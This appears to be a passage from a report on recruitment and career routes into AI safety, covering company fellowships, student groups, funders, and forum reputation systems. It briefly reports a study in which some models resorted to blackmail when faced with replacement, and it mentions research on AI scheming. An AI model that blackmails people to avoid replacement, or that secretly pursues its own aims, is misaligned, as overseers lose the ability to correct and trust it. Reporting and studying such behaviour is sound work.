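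These figures are also company-reported, and Anthropic doesn't break them down by cohort or give the number of applicants alongside them. If the 35% applies to about 200 people, at least 70 fellows have joined. In the 2025 headcount of the field, Anthropic's entire safety staff was listed as 40. Anthropic may have expanded very quickly or define safety work broadly, but the difference also adds to the evidence that the headcount was too low.

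An Anthropic advert describes a selection process that starts with an application and a reference check, followed by technical assessments and interviews, and then a research discussion. On Glassdoor, a site where people review employers, one applicant reported taking a 90-minute coding test with four questions. Another wrote in March 2026 that Anthropic emailed their referees at the start and went no further until the references had checked out. Both accounts are anonymous and come from people who got no offer, and the process may have changed between cohorts.

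If references do come first, an applicant without a suitable referee could drop out before anyone has seen their code. By contrast, mentors in MATS's summer 2026 process could read references only at the final stage. If Anthropic only wanted brief confirmation that applicants had done the work they claimed, the check would exclude hardly anyone, since a former manager could supply it. But asking for praise from someone well known in AI safety would exclude most newcomers.

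The fellowship also works as a four-month job trial, which gives Anthropic the direct experience that employers say they trust most. Anthropic spends roughly $127,000 on each fellow, based on an advertised stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, before counting mentors' time. If 35% join, that comes to about $360,000 per hire, slightly more than the $350,000 starting salary in its alignment advert. Anthropic also gets the fellows' research for this money, so it isn't purely a recruitment cost. Still, a non-profit with ten staff could hardly afford to vet strangers this way.

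Anthropic might have hired some of these people without the fellowship, because they had already passed its tests and interviews. The 35% also leaves out fellows who turned down an offer, so it understates how many the company wanted to hire.

The publication rate is hard to interpret too. It falls short of the original aim of a paper from every fellow, but some recent fellows won't have had time to finish, and Anthropic doesn't say whether "published work" includes blog posts. The work Anthropic lists includes TASTE, the study of research proposals. A fellow's paper is better evidence that they can carry out a project than that they can find one, because mentors pitch the ideas and fellows then choose among and shape them.

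OpenAI's fellowship is newer and keeps fellows further from the company. The first cohort started on 14 September 2026 and runs until 5 February 2027. OpenAI gives fellows a stipend, mentors and credits for using its models, but no access to its internal systems. They can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley. Each has to produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or dataset, but it is much too early to judge the cohort by its papers. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't give the number of places or mention jobs afterwards.

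OpenAI required fellowship applicants to provide contact details for referees, although Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* had reported that they would need letters. Asking for contacts is easier on applicants who don't know a professor or senior researcher well enough to request a letter, and it lets selectors approach only the referees of serious candidates.

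OpenAI announced its safety fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Outside fellows can't replace safety staff who work on unreleased models, because the fellows don't have access to those models.

Google DeepMind's safety team recruits for permanent posts through interviews. It screens CVs and applicants' notes, then holds a short interview that it says doesn't reward lots of practice. A fairly small number of candidates go on to about four more interviews, and a very small number meet particular teams. The process usually takes at least a couple of months. If practice does little to help in the short interview, candidates whose friends have already been through it should have less of an advantage.

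The team also allows AI coding agents in all its engineering interviews and expects most people who refuse to use them to fail. These interviews resemble the job more closely than a test of unaided coding would, but nobody seems to have published evidence that they predict job performance better.

### Engineering and production roles

People can also do safety work at these companies without becoming researchers first. Anthropic advises applicants with an engineering background to apply as engineers, saying they will do better in the interviews and have just as much influence over the company's direction. It says all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author. The job title therefore affects how the company tests applicants more than what work they end up doing.

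Other jobs put safety methods into products. Google DeepMind's research engineers build systems to control AI agents and help product teams adopt the safety team's research. Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) advertises a much more senior job, which requires a PhD or equivalent experience, six years in machine learning and at least one scientific publication. Preferred candidates also have five years in safety or alignment, including work on training models from human feedback, and a record of reducing risks "at scale". Five years before the advert, ChatGPT was still well over a year from release. Hardly anyone outside a few large companies could have done such work on a widely used product.

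Companies can also fill safety posts by moving their own engineers, which is probably common because those engineers already know the company's training systems. Their managers have seen their work, so a degree or a famous former employer should matter much less than it would for an outsider. The companies don't appear to publish how many safety staff arrive this way, so a count of only advertised vacancies and fellowships could miss a large route into safety teams. This route is open only to people who have already passed the company's ordinary hiring process.

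### What a famous employer shows about a researcher

People who have worked at a famous company may well produce better or more widely read research than people who haven't. The company may have picked more capable people, but it also gives them computing power, experienced colleagues and a name that attracts readers. An employer who hires them away gets their ability and whatever they learned from those colleagues, but not the company's models or computers.

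The hiring process is long enough that it probably selects for ability to some degree. But the companies don't seem to have published any comparison of interview scores with later research performance, so outsiders can't tell how well it works.

Better resources would help researchers at frontier companies even if the companies hired at random. Google DeepMind tells applicants that its models, its knowledge of how they were made and its computing power allow safety research that would be hard to do outside a frontier company. This fits the evidence that professors' output depends partly on where they work. But Transformer reports that access varies within companies, and that some employees have little more than academics do. A company's name on a CV therefore doesn't reliably show even what resources someone had.

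Fellowships show that some good company research doesn't need privileged access. Anthropic's fellows developed a method for tracing some of the steps by which a model reaches an answer, and released it so that outsiders could use it on supported models. But the fellows had about $15,000 a month for computing, nearly twice what MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows, and regular help from Anthropic's researchers. If an independent researcher produced something less impressive, the difference could easily be due to the money or the mentors.

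The company's name probably also affects how people receive the work, as it seems to have done with reviewers at the web search conference. Citations to a company's research will therefore partly reflect the company's reputation. Google DeepMind's safety team tells applicants, as a reason to join, that Google's reputation gives its actions more influence on policy than other companies' actions might have.

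Published output figures can't separate these causes. MATS reports that its first 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers with more than 7,400 citations, or roughly 49 a paper. It also reports an h-index of 37, which means that 37 papers have at least 37 citations each and the rest have at most 37. About three-quarters of the papers therefore fall below the average, and a few highly cited ones could decide any comparison with another organisation. MATS's mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so many of its papers would also count towards a company's total.

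No study of AI safety researchers seems to have separated the four explanations. Researchers could start with people who narrowly missed a company fellowship, and so are about as able as those who narrowly got in. They could randomly assign each person a computing budget, a company mentor, both or neither. Differences between the groups would show how much money and mentoring contribute. Experts could then rate the resulting papers, along with papers by the company's own fellows, without seeing who wrote them. If papers with equal ratings received more citations when they carried the company's name, the extra citations would probably come from attention.

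If mentoring raised the share who publish from 50% to 65%, such an experiment would need about 170 people with a mentor and 170 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic has had only slightly more than 200 fellows, so several companies would have to take part. Each paper would also need several raters, because safety researchers often disagree.

It would be easier to follow people who change employers and compare their work before and after the move. If a researcher's output falls after they leave a company, its resources probably contributed. But people don't move at random, and some leave because their work was going badly. Contracts can also interrupt their careers. According to Fortune, Google DeepMind enforces clauses that stop some AI researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months. A drop in papers during that time would not show how either workplace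 affects a researcher's output.

### When companies limit what researchers publish

Companies can also hold back research. Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control from around 2022 over what staff could publish, as they began to commercialise their products. The former OpenAI employee who described reviewers' concern with appearances said the review process also affected which projects people chose, since few want to spend months on a paper the company may not release. A former OpenAI researcher said it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI would be than claims about its downsides.

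This evidence comes from a few former staff at one company and may not reflect current practice there or elsewhere. Companies do publish some alarming results. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces and found that some resorted to blackmail when faced with replacement. Such research may be easier to publish at a company that wants a reputation for taking risks seriously than at one that wants to reassure customers.

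A company's review of papers before publication can make its researchers look better or worse than they are. Suppose a researcher writes ten papers that would earn 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 citations. If the company releases only the five strongest, the researcher's average rises from 55 citations to 80, while the total falls from 550 to 400. An equally good researcher outside the company who publishes all ten would look worse on the average and better on the total. If reviewers instead hold back papers that embarrass the company, both numbers could fall, because those papers could be the strongest ones.

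Some of a company researcher's best work may be intended only for use inside the company. OpenAI's misalignment advert mentions "influential internal or external papers", and Google DeepMind's team expects to spend more of its effort putting its research into practice. Other employers can't read internal papers, so a researcher who leaves has to depend on former colleagues to vouch for that work.

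## Student groups, fellowships and shared offices as routes into the field

Unlike researchers leaving a frontier company, most newcomers to AI safety have no former colleagues in the field who can vouch for them. Their first useful contacts tend to come through a student group, a retreat or a friend, sometimes years before they apply for anything. Who makes these contacts depends partly on where people study and live, and partly on which places the field's funders support.

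### How people first got involved

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed 217 people, most of whom worked, or hoped to work, on protecting the long-term future, which includes AI safety but also subjects such as preventing pandemics. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most invitations went to people whom the foundation or its advisers already knew and expected to have especially valuable careers.

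About 61% of the respondents had studied at one of 15 leading universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one. For undergraduate degrees alone, the share from the 15 universities was 44%, compared with about 15% in a broader survey of effective altruists the year before. Famous universities may produce far more of the people who do this work, but the foundation's advisers may also have known more people from those universities. The survey can't separate these explanations because the advisers helped choose who took part.

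Respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of about 20. For 36% of them, someone they knew personally played some part in this. In the larger EA Survey of 2020, Rethink Priorities let each person give only one answer about how they first heard of effective altruism. Personal contacts were the most common answer, at 16.3%.

Personal contact seems to have mattered even more later on. When respondents named the few things that had most increased their impact, organisations got about 40% of the credit and conversations with particular people about 30%. Books and other writing got 15%, and local groups and discussion platforms 10%. Rose cautions that this is only one of several ways to divide the credit. The survey also mostly recorded success stories, so it provides little information about people who met the same community and were put off by it.

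The foundation ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker on the team that ran the survey, reports that 25% of the 329 respondents listed a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers. The careers charity 80,000 Hours came next with 20%, then effective altruism conferences with 12%. Only six people (2%) named MATS, but the answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new.

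The grantmaker was evaluating its own grants, and found that 60% of respondents had listed something it funded. It acknowledges two problems with this result. It recruited some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and people answering a funder's questions may think first of the projects that funder pays for.

The same grantmaker collected career stories that show how a group can lead to a job. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety society and met Redwood Research's Buck Shlegeris at one of its retreats. He then did MATS at Redwood and has worked there since. Kaufman thinks he probably owes the job to a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, says students in the same society kept reminding him to apply for things and made sure he didn't get lost along the way.

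The grantmaker acknowledges hand-picking these examples. An equally able student elsewhere might have entered the field another way or might never have considered it. Nobody has interviewed a comparable group of people who did not enter the field.

### Which universities get the money

In 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) decided to concentrate its grants for student-group organisers on selected "focus universities". It chose them mainly for their record of producing very influential graduates, such as Nobel laureates, politicians and major philanthropists, according to *CEA's Community Building Grants are becoming more targeted*. University rankings and the quality of the existing group also counted. CEA didn't have enough staff to help every group closely and wanted to try intensive support with a few first. Groups elsewhere could apply to a separate fund.

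CEA was looking for students who might become influential in any field, so a university that trains future ministers does as well on its main criterion as one that trains future scientists. Its choice of universities is therefore poor evidence about where the best AI safety researchers study. One commenter suggested adding Carnegie Mellon and three other universities, partly because they were strong in AI.

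When CEA advertised for full-time campus organisers, it argued that talented, ambitious and altruistic people cluster at top universities, and that students are still choosing their careers and values. It thought the best organisers could each help about ten people a year into exceptionally valuable careers, although some would have got there anyway.

*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose 2021), which CEA also cited, reports that groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of the credit that respondents gave to all local and university groups, or 53% when some respondents were given more weight than others. But these four universities' groups had existed for much longer than many others. Several respondents had also founded or run the groups they credited, so some of the benefit may have come from leading a group.

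Even if funders knew each group's share of the credit for past researchers, they couldn't tell from that where to spend the next grant. Suppose a famous university's group has 400 members, 5% of whom go on to work in AI safety, and a smaller group elsewhere has 50 members, 10% of whom do. The famous group produces 20 researchers and the smaller one produces five, so the famous group gets 80% of the credit. But if those rates held as the groups grew, recruiting ten more members would produce twice as many additional researchers at the smaller group.

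In 2022 CEA closed its programme for focus universities and sent organisers to a new Open Philanthropy fellowship that accepted applications from any university. CEA closed the programme because it had been trying to support too many kinds of group at once, and said it still thought just as highly of work at the focus universities. In a CEA survey, full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated its help at 4.2 out of 7 on average, and help from other organisations at 5.1.

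Two years later CEA returned to giving intensive support to a few groups, all in the United States or Britain: those at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. Its general programme had supported 189 organisers in 34 countries that year. By June 2027 CEA wants at least ten groups at top universities to be helping eight or more people in each graduating class act seriously on effective altruism's ideas. It has since reported reviving several of the groups, including Stanford's.

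Joris, who ran CEA's university team, wrote that most of the talented people the movement would want "are just not at these few institutions". He also said he was sad that so few people have such large opportunities to shape the world. He argued for focusing on students at these institutions anyway, because they have those opportunities whether or not anyone likes it, and CEA should take the chance to influence what they do with them. This argument depends on the students later having power or money, so it works better for recruiting politicians and donors than for recruiting people to run experiments.

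Student groups devoted to AI safety have formed alongside the effective altruism ones. Justen, Base and Li surveyed AI safety experts in 2023, and most of the 19 who replied wanted the top 20 universities to have separate groups for the two subjects. CEA staff had invited 54 people they knew of, so these aren't the views of the whole field. Kairos (2026), a non-profit that funds and advises AI safety groups, says it now supports over 100 student organisers a semester, up from 15 when it started in 2024.

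AI safety groups still follow the university rankings to some extent. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities and is looking for students to start more. Its priority list is much more varied than CEA's ten universities, and includes Duke and Johns Hopkins, but also Ohio State, Texas A&M, the historically Black universities Howard and Spelman, and small colleges such as Grinnell. The initiative started with only the United States because its organisers had limited time and knew American universities best, but they say they will take leads from other countries and hope to expand.

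### What fellows do before and after

Many group members go on to apply for fellowships. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* follows people through nine of the more advanced ones, including MATS, ERA and GovAI, which trains researchers in AI governance. Clay found 647 people whose LinkedIn profiles mentioned one of the nine and recorded which other fellowships each had done.

About a fifth of them (139) had done at least one other fellowship. Of these, 80 had done one before and 72 one after, so 13 had done both. The table covers the six programmes with more than 50 profiles.

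| Programme | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA fellows were about three times as likely as MATS fellows to do another fellowship afterwards. The difference is unlikely to be chance, since the 95% intervals are roughly 13 to 30% for ERA and 4 to 11% for MATS. Clay suggests that ERA works as an earlier stage, and that the MATS figure fits that programme's reputation as one of the most prestigious. But most MATS fellows who want more time can get an extension from MATS itself, so they don't need to join another programme. A second fellowship can also mean that the first one didn't lead to a job. Some of the 647 fellows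 were also still in a fellowship, so they hadn't had a chance to do another.

People who moved between programmes mostly stayed within either technical research or governance. Clay found 13 links between MATS and SPAR, which offers part-time mentored projects, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp. In governance, GovAI had 13 links with ERA and nine with IAPS, a policy institute. There were only six links between MATS and ERA, though both are large programmes.

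Clay was surprised that so few people had done an earlier fellowship, and took this to mean that the programmes mostly recruit from outside the usual sequence. The data don't support this very well because, as he notes, people often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles. Someone who did SPAR and then MATS may list only MATS.

Clay also estimated that around 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety. Several readers found this surprisingly high. He replied that he had produced the figure quickly, with AI tools and his own judgement of each job, and had no formal definition of working in the field. About 4.5% of the alumni, or 30 people, had jobs at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

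Using LinkedIn data probably inflates the 80% figure, because people who have left AI safety have less reason to list a fellowship in it. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 fellows stay in the field, and that 70% of them list the fellowship, compared with 40% of the 300 who leave. A search would find 490 people who stayed and 120 who left, and show about 80% still in the field when the true figure was 70%.

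Job histories don't show why a fellowship helped. In MATS's voluntary alumni survey, described earlier, respondents named better skills most often (32 mentions), but two benefits of knowing people, professional connections and a mentor's reference, together got 45. Another 13 respondents credited individual support from MATS staff. But someone with a new job can't easily tell whether their skills or their mentor impressed the employer.

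### Acquaintances, friends and go-betweens

Sociologists call the connection between close friends or colleagues a strong tie, and the connection between acquaintances a weak one. In the 1970s the American sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that weak ties are often more useful for finding work. Close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news, while an acquaintance knows different people and hears about other jobs.

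A close-knit student group can leave its members less well informed about jobs than its size suggests, unless some of them also know people elsewhere. Suppose a student has ten friends, each with a 20% chance of hearing about a particular vacancy. If they hear about jobs independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one can tell the student. If all ten rely on the same two organisers for news, and each organiser independently has a 20% chance of hearing, the student's chance falls to 36%.

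The largest test of Granovetter's idea, *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022), analysed experiments in which LinkedIn randomly varied the connections it suggested to more than 20 million members over five years. Weaker ties generally led to more job moves. The weakest ties helped most when the researchers measured strength by how much two people interacted, but moderately weak ties helped most when they measured it by the number of mutual connections. Strong ties were more useful in less digital industries.

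The result therefore concerns acquaintances made through a website, and it measures whether people changed jobs, not how well they did the new job. It fits the way newcomers to AI safety find out about openings. It doesn't contradict what employers told MATS about trusting people they have worked with, because someone who knows an applicant only through LinkedIn can pass on an advert but can't vouch for the applicant's work.

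People often need a weak tie first and a strong one later. Kaufman barely knew the person he talked to at the retreat, but Redwood's staff had worked with him by the time they hired him. A student who lacks that initial contact may never get the chance to form a closer one.

Go-betweens supply many of these first contacts. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support said he met about two new people a week, mostly early in their research careers, and worked out whom they should talk to. He thought people put off approaching strangers because rejection hurts. When Neel Nanda was a student, an adviser at 80,000 Hours put him in touch with people working on AI safety, some of whom he already knew but hadn't thought to contact.

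A broker can also refer people to employers. Joan Gass of CEA wrote that recruiters from effective altruism organisations constantly asked her to recommend people who ran student groups. She thought running a group well was evidence of many important skills, and she may have been right. But a recruiter who relies on her will hear only about students she knows of, and CEA was giving most of its attention to groups at a few universities.

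Kairos is trying to make this less haphazard with Talent Commons, a shared database of people who have taken part in programmes or applied for jobs. It is testing the database with several American organisations and wants it to become the usual place to look for candidates. People can see everything on their own profile, add to it, or leave the database, which gives them much more control than they have over an informal reference. But if most employers used one database, a poor early assessment could affect every later job application, and people who had never got into a programme might not appear in it.

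### The same cities and the same funders

Much of AI safety research happens in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings and are often friends, former colleagues or couples. The founder of the Alignment Research Center, for example, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

Shared offices bring together people from different employers. Constellation, in Berkeley, houses researchers from several organisations and hosts fellows and visitors. Wu counts the chance to visit it among the most important influences on his career. When CEA hired campus organisers, it offered them desks in its Oxford office, which it shared with two research institutes. Nobody seems to have compared people who got desks in these offices with similar people who didn't, so the evidence that offices help careers comes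 from people whose careers went well.

Student groups, fellowships and shared offices might help newcomers find colleagues, advice and money. Marius Hobbhahn developed his research agenda during MATS and met some of the first members of his team there. People he talked to in the Bay Area, including his mentor, encouraged him to start an organisation, which became Apollo Research. Philanthropists in the same community paid for its launch. In a more scattered field, he might have taken far longer to find these people and funds, if he had found them at all. Researchers who expect powerful AI soon put a high value on saving that time.

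People who know each other well may find it hard to judge each other's work. A grantmaker may have to turn down someone they share an office with, or may be helping a friend by approving a proposal. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these situations in good faith. Declaring a conflict of interest helps, but in such a small network, everyone who understands the work may have a connection to the applicant.

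People who talk to each other every day may also make the same mistakes. If four funders judge independently, and each has a 50% chance of overlooking a good but unusual project, all four will miss it about 6% of the time. If they form their opinions together, they could all miss it 50% of the time, and their four rejections would still look like independent judgments.

Transformer quotes one group of researchers who see this danger in work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They write that most of the alarming papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close community that already expected advanced AI soon. They compare this with research 50 years ago on teaching language to apes, when scientists saw what they hoped to see. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously. Overlapping authorship doesn't show that any particular result is wrong,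 but it is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the experiments.

Coefficient Giving adds to this concentration by funding many of the steps into the field. Its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. It funds many organisations, including university groups, BlueDot's courses, MATS, 80,000 Hours, CEA and Constellation, and has promised Kairos $50 million over two years. An applicant could easily go from a student group to a course, a fellowship and a shared office, all run by organisations that depend on one foundation.

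The foundation influences which programmes exist and how they define talent. Kairos, for example, says the foundation's staff substantially shaped its new strategy. The foundation doesn't choose the individual students and fellows, and different selectors may well disagree about the same person, but an employer who sees three of these programmes on a CV should still be a little wary of counting them as three independent endorsements.

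### Who is left out

Someone who can't move to one of these cities misses many chance meetings of the kind described in the career stories. Adam Shimi, then at AI Safety Camp, told Chris that people need a visa to stay in the Bay Area or Britain, and that it was hard to get funding without a personal recommendation. He wanted to set up a research centre in the European Union, partly to evaluate people outside the American and British social circles. His interview is several years old and he was arguing for his own project, but living elsewhere probably still makes it harder to get the recommendations that funders want.

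Reserving a group for students at the top ten universities adds to the problem by making it harder for foreigners to join, even if nobody intended it. A British student can apply to Oxford at home fees and with qualifications the university knows well, while a student in Poland or Brazil must usually find more money and take exams or classes in a second language. Much of the field's discussion also takes place in English, on forums and at events where newcomers have to argue confidently with strangers.

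Richard, a researcher who had left AI safety, told Chris that money was the biggest barrier. Several of the successful people in the career stories took time off from university for an internship or a project. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, went to the Bay Area expecting to stay three days but stayed six weeks, which led to an internship at Redwood. A student who has to earn money in the holidays, or whose visa requires full-time study, can't do this.

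Funders have offered some financial help. Hobbhahn says a personal grant removed his worries about whether AI safety research was financially responsible. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* lists about $6.8 million in grants to individuals from 2022 to 2024, for careers that could reduce catastrophic risks. If each grant were $50,000, that would support about 135 people over three years, so it can have met only a small part of the need. People also have to know such grants exist and be able to write a convincing application.

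Remote programmes reach more people. CEA runs online discussion groups that anyone can apply to join, and Kairos runs SPAR, which lets people do part-time research with a remote mentor. But SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500. Even if it accepted 700, it would reject almost nine in ten applicants, so it is no longer an easy way into the field for people with no contacts.

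Remote work may also build weaker relationships. Nanda did one of his early internships from eight time zones away and describes it as "a bit of a mess". Kairos believes that short in-person workshops are the best way to persuade people who already know about AI safety to start working on it full-time. It planned six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. If Kairos is right, people who can't travel are missing the most effective kind of help, but Kairos doesn't report a comparison with online workshops of the same length.

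### Programmes built for researchers

People who want to manage projects, run events or talk to politicians face a different obstacle, because most of the selective fellowships look for researchers. Research ability and management ability may be only weakly related. If the two had a correlation of 0.3 and a fellowship admitted the top 5% of people on research ability, only about one in seven of the top 5% of managers would get in. The rest would miss the mentors, colleagues and credential that come with a place.

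A fellowship can also help a researcher get a job that involves no research. An employer who wants an operations manager committed to AI safety may see MATS on a CV as proof of commitment, while a manager with ten years' experience in another industry has nothing comparable to show. Earlier interviews found that employers also rely heavily on personal contacts to fill such jobs. Missing a fellowship may therefore harm applicants for these jobs more than it harms researchers, who can publish work instead.

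Organisations have a reasonable case for preferring people with a research background even for some management jobs. A manager who sets research priorities has to understand the research, and an organisation can probably teach a good researcher to manage faster than it can teach an experienced manager machine learning. This applies much less to running a conference or dealing with the press.

In April 2026 Kairos argued that AI safety was now shorter of generalists than of researchers, and it has since worked with Constellation to launch the Generator Residency for them. MATS has also added a track for people who want to found organisations or help the field grow. Kairos was hiring for ten posts when it described the shortage, so it had direct experience of the problem but also an interest in persuading others of it. A residency should help newcomers most if its selectors use tests that an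 experienced manager from outside the field can pass, and least if they look for people who have already run a student group.

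## Reputation and shared beliefs on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

A researcher who doesn't get a fellowship can still post work online. Many people in AI safety read LessWrong, a public forum that grew out of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason more accurately. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, which is smaller and more selective. Neither site requires a degree. Readers' votes and the trust of established members largely determine whose work gets attention. These readers may favour people who share their beliefs as well as people who do good research.

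### Votes and moderation on LessWrong

Users vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes an author receives add up to a score called karma. Votes from users with more karma count for more. A normal vote takes one click, and a strong vote takes a longer press. The table lists some of the vote weights from a guide by jimrandomh and other LessWrong users.

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
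|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Suppose a newcomer posts a criticism of a popular line of research. Posts start with a strong upvote from their author by default, which is worth one point for this newcomer. Twelve other newcomers upvote the post, then a reader with 10,000 karma and another with 1,000 each give it a strong downvote. The score is 1 + 12 − 9 − 6 = −2, although 13 people voted for the post and only two against. If every vote counted equally, the score would be +11. If an author with 10,000 karma had published the same text and received the same votes from others, the score would be +6, because the author's own vote would add nine points instead of one.

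That default comes from a commenter on *Vote Strength*, a copy of the guide with readers' discussion. The commenter rarely casts strong votes on comments but often does so in disputes over community norms. If other established users do the same, the weights matter most in those disputes. Another commenter recalls that the weights were partly meant to stop waves of new users from swamping the site and its culture.

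Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, which also weights votes by karma, have disagreed about whether it should. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that the weighting worsens groupthink by letting a fairly small number of people decide what others see. Its author had written fewer than a dozen full posts but already had a strong vote worth about five times a beginner's. *Vote power should scale with karma* replies that people with high karma usually have good taste in posts and that their votes make moderation manageable. It concedes that the system could fail if high-karma users represented an old orthodoxy that newcomers wanted to leave behind, but its author doesn't see this happening.

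High-karma users are poorly placed to notice that problem, and neither side offers data. A forum could ask outside experts to rate a sample of posts without seeing who wrote them or how they scored, then check whether karma-weighted or equal votes better matched the experts' ratings.

Votes also affect how much people can post. According to *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, in January 2025 the site limited by default how much users with less than 5 karma could post. The post describes the typical downvoted newcomer as arguing poorly, writing unclearly, being rude or going over old topics without adding anything. In *What's with all the bans recently?*, a moderator writes that sincere effort isn't enough, because LessWrong has "a particular culture" and many people who try hard don't fit it.

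Most of these standards would improve any forum. The rule about old topics is harder on outsiders, because following it requires knowing what regulars have already discussed. Someone who has done years of relevant research but knows little of the site's archive could easily break it.

### Membership of the Alignment Forum

On the Alignment Forum, existing members' trust matters even more than votes. Its *Welcome & FAQ!*, last revised around August 2021, puts membership at about 50 to 100 people, who can post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. The FAQ describes them as researchers at organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment non-profit, along with those researchers' collaborators.

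People are usually invited to become Alignment Forum members only after several members are excited about their work. Doing alignment research for a living doesn't guarantee membership, even if the research is very good. The forum's FAQ advises newcomers to write good posts on LessWrong and join discussions there. Several hundred people had contributed to the Alignment Forum by 2021, so most contributors weren't members.

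In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher describes applying three times and reaching the moderators only through a personal connection. He had co-written a long review of interpretability research that appeared on the forum, but couldn't reply to comments on it there. He worried that a system based so heavily on trust would look like an "old boys' club", and suggested publishing acceptance rates or examples of track records sufficient for membership.

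A member of the forum's team apologised and said the problem with replies was a bug. The team mostly chose whom to invite and treated applications as background information, so applicants shouldn't have expected an answer. It set a high bar for membership because members curate as well as write. When the team planned the forum, nearly all the researchers it consulted said they wouldn't join an open one, because open forums attract so many poor comments. The team also lacked the staff to run trial memberships.

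The two disagreed about what counts as a closed forum. The team member pointed out that anyone can read the Alignment Forum, while much academic discussion happens in private. The applicant replied that anyone can submit a paper to a conference and, if it gets in, take part in the discussion. He had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get his review onto the forum.

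The August 2021 changes met some of his requests. Non-members can now submit a post directly. According to the FAQ, they will get a decision within three days and at least one sentence explaining any rejection. Meanwhile, the post appears on LessWrong, where discussion by several members counts in its favour. Newcomers therefore no longer need a friend on the team to get an answer, but it still helps if some members already read their work.

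### A study of the community

Ahmed and colleagues (2024; preprint 2023), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treat the forums as part of an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They study how this community develops and maintains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational habits. The article examines four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

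Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In their hypothetical example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads the forums, and takes a job building language models because of what people there say about doing good. The student then spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Members who find jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations carry the community's ideas with them. They conclude that this gives the community lasting influence over public debate about AI, even when outsiders criticise its ideas.

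This describes well how one set of beliefs could shape both a career and the research it produces. But the study deliberately leaves out parallel communities such as AI ethics, so it can't show that AI safety researchers are unusually close-knit. Particle physicists, for example, also train together, read the same preprints and move between a few institutions. A description of four activities also can't show how much members agree, or whether people with other beliefs would have reached different conclusions from the same experiments.

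Later writers sometimes cite the preprint to support a stronger claim. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites it among works that criticise AI safety's ties to effective altruism and rationalism for making people think alike and excluding outsiders. The ties may well have these effects, but establishing that would take a comparison with another field.

When someone shared the article on LessWrong, it drew three comments, none of which discussed its argument. One reader complained about the long paragraphs and couldn't find the main point, the poster explained that it wasn't their paper, and the third comment was a suggestion to reformat abstracts to suit the site.

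### Ranking risks in the expected order

Employers in many industries prefer people who resemble them. The sociologist Lauren Rivera called this cultural matching in a 2012 study of elite American investment banks, law firms and consultancies. She interviewed 120 people involved in hiring. They wanted competent recruits, but they also looked for people who shared their hobbies, experiences and ways of presenting themselves, and they often gave this similarity more weight than differences in ability.

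Rivera studied similarity in tastes and manners. In AI safety, people might instead be similar in their beliefs about which dangers are most serious, and MATS has a measure close to this. Applicants for summer 2026 ranked a set of AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with the mentors' choices. The last column multiplies the published percentages by the number of applicants.

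| Applicants by score | Number | Average score | Share ranked by a stream | Approximate number ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% | 17 |
| Second fifth | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% | 23 |
| Middle fifth | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% | 37 |
| Fourth fifth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% | 47 |
| Highest fifth | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% | 64 |

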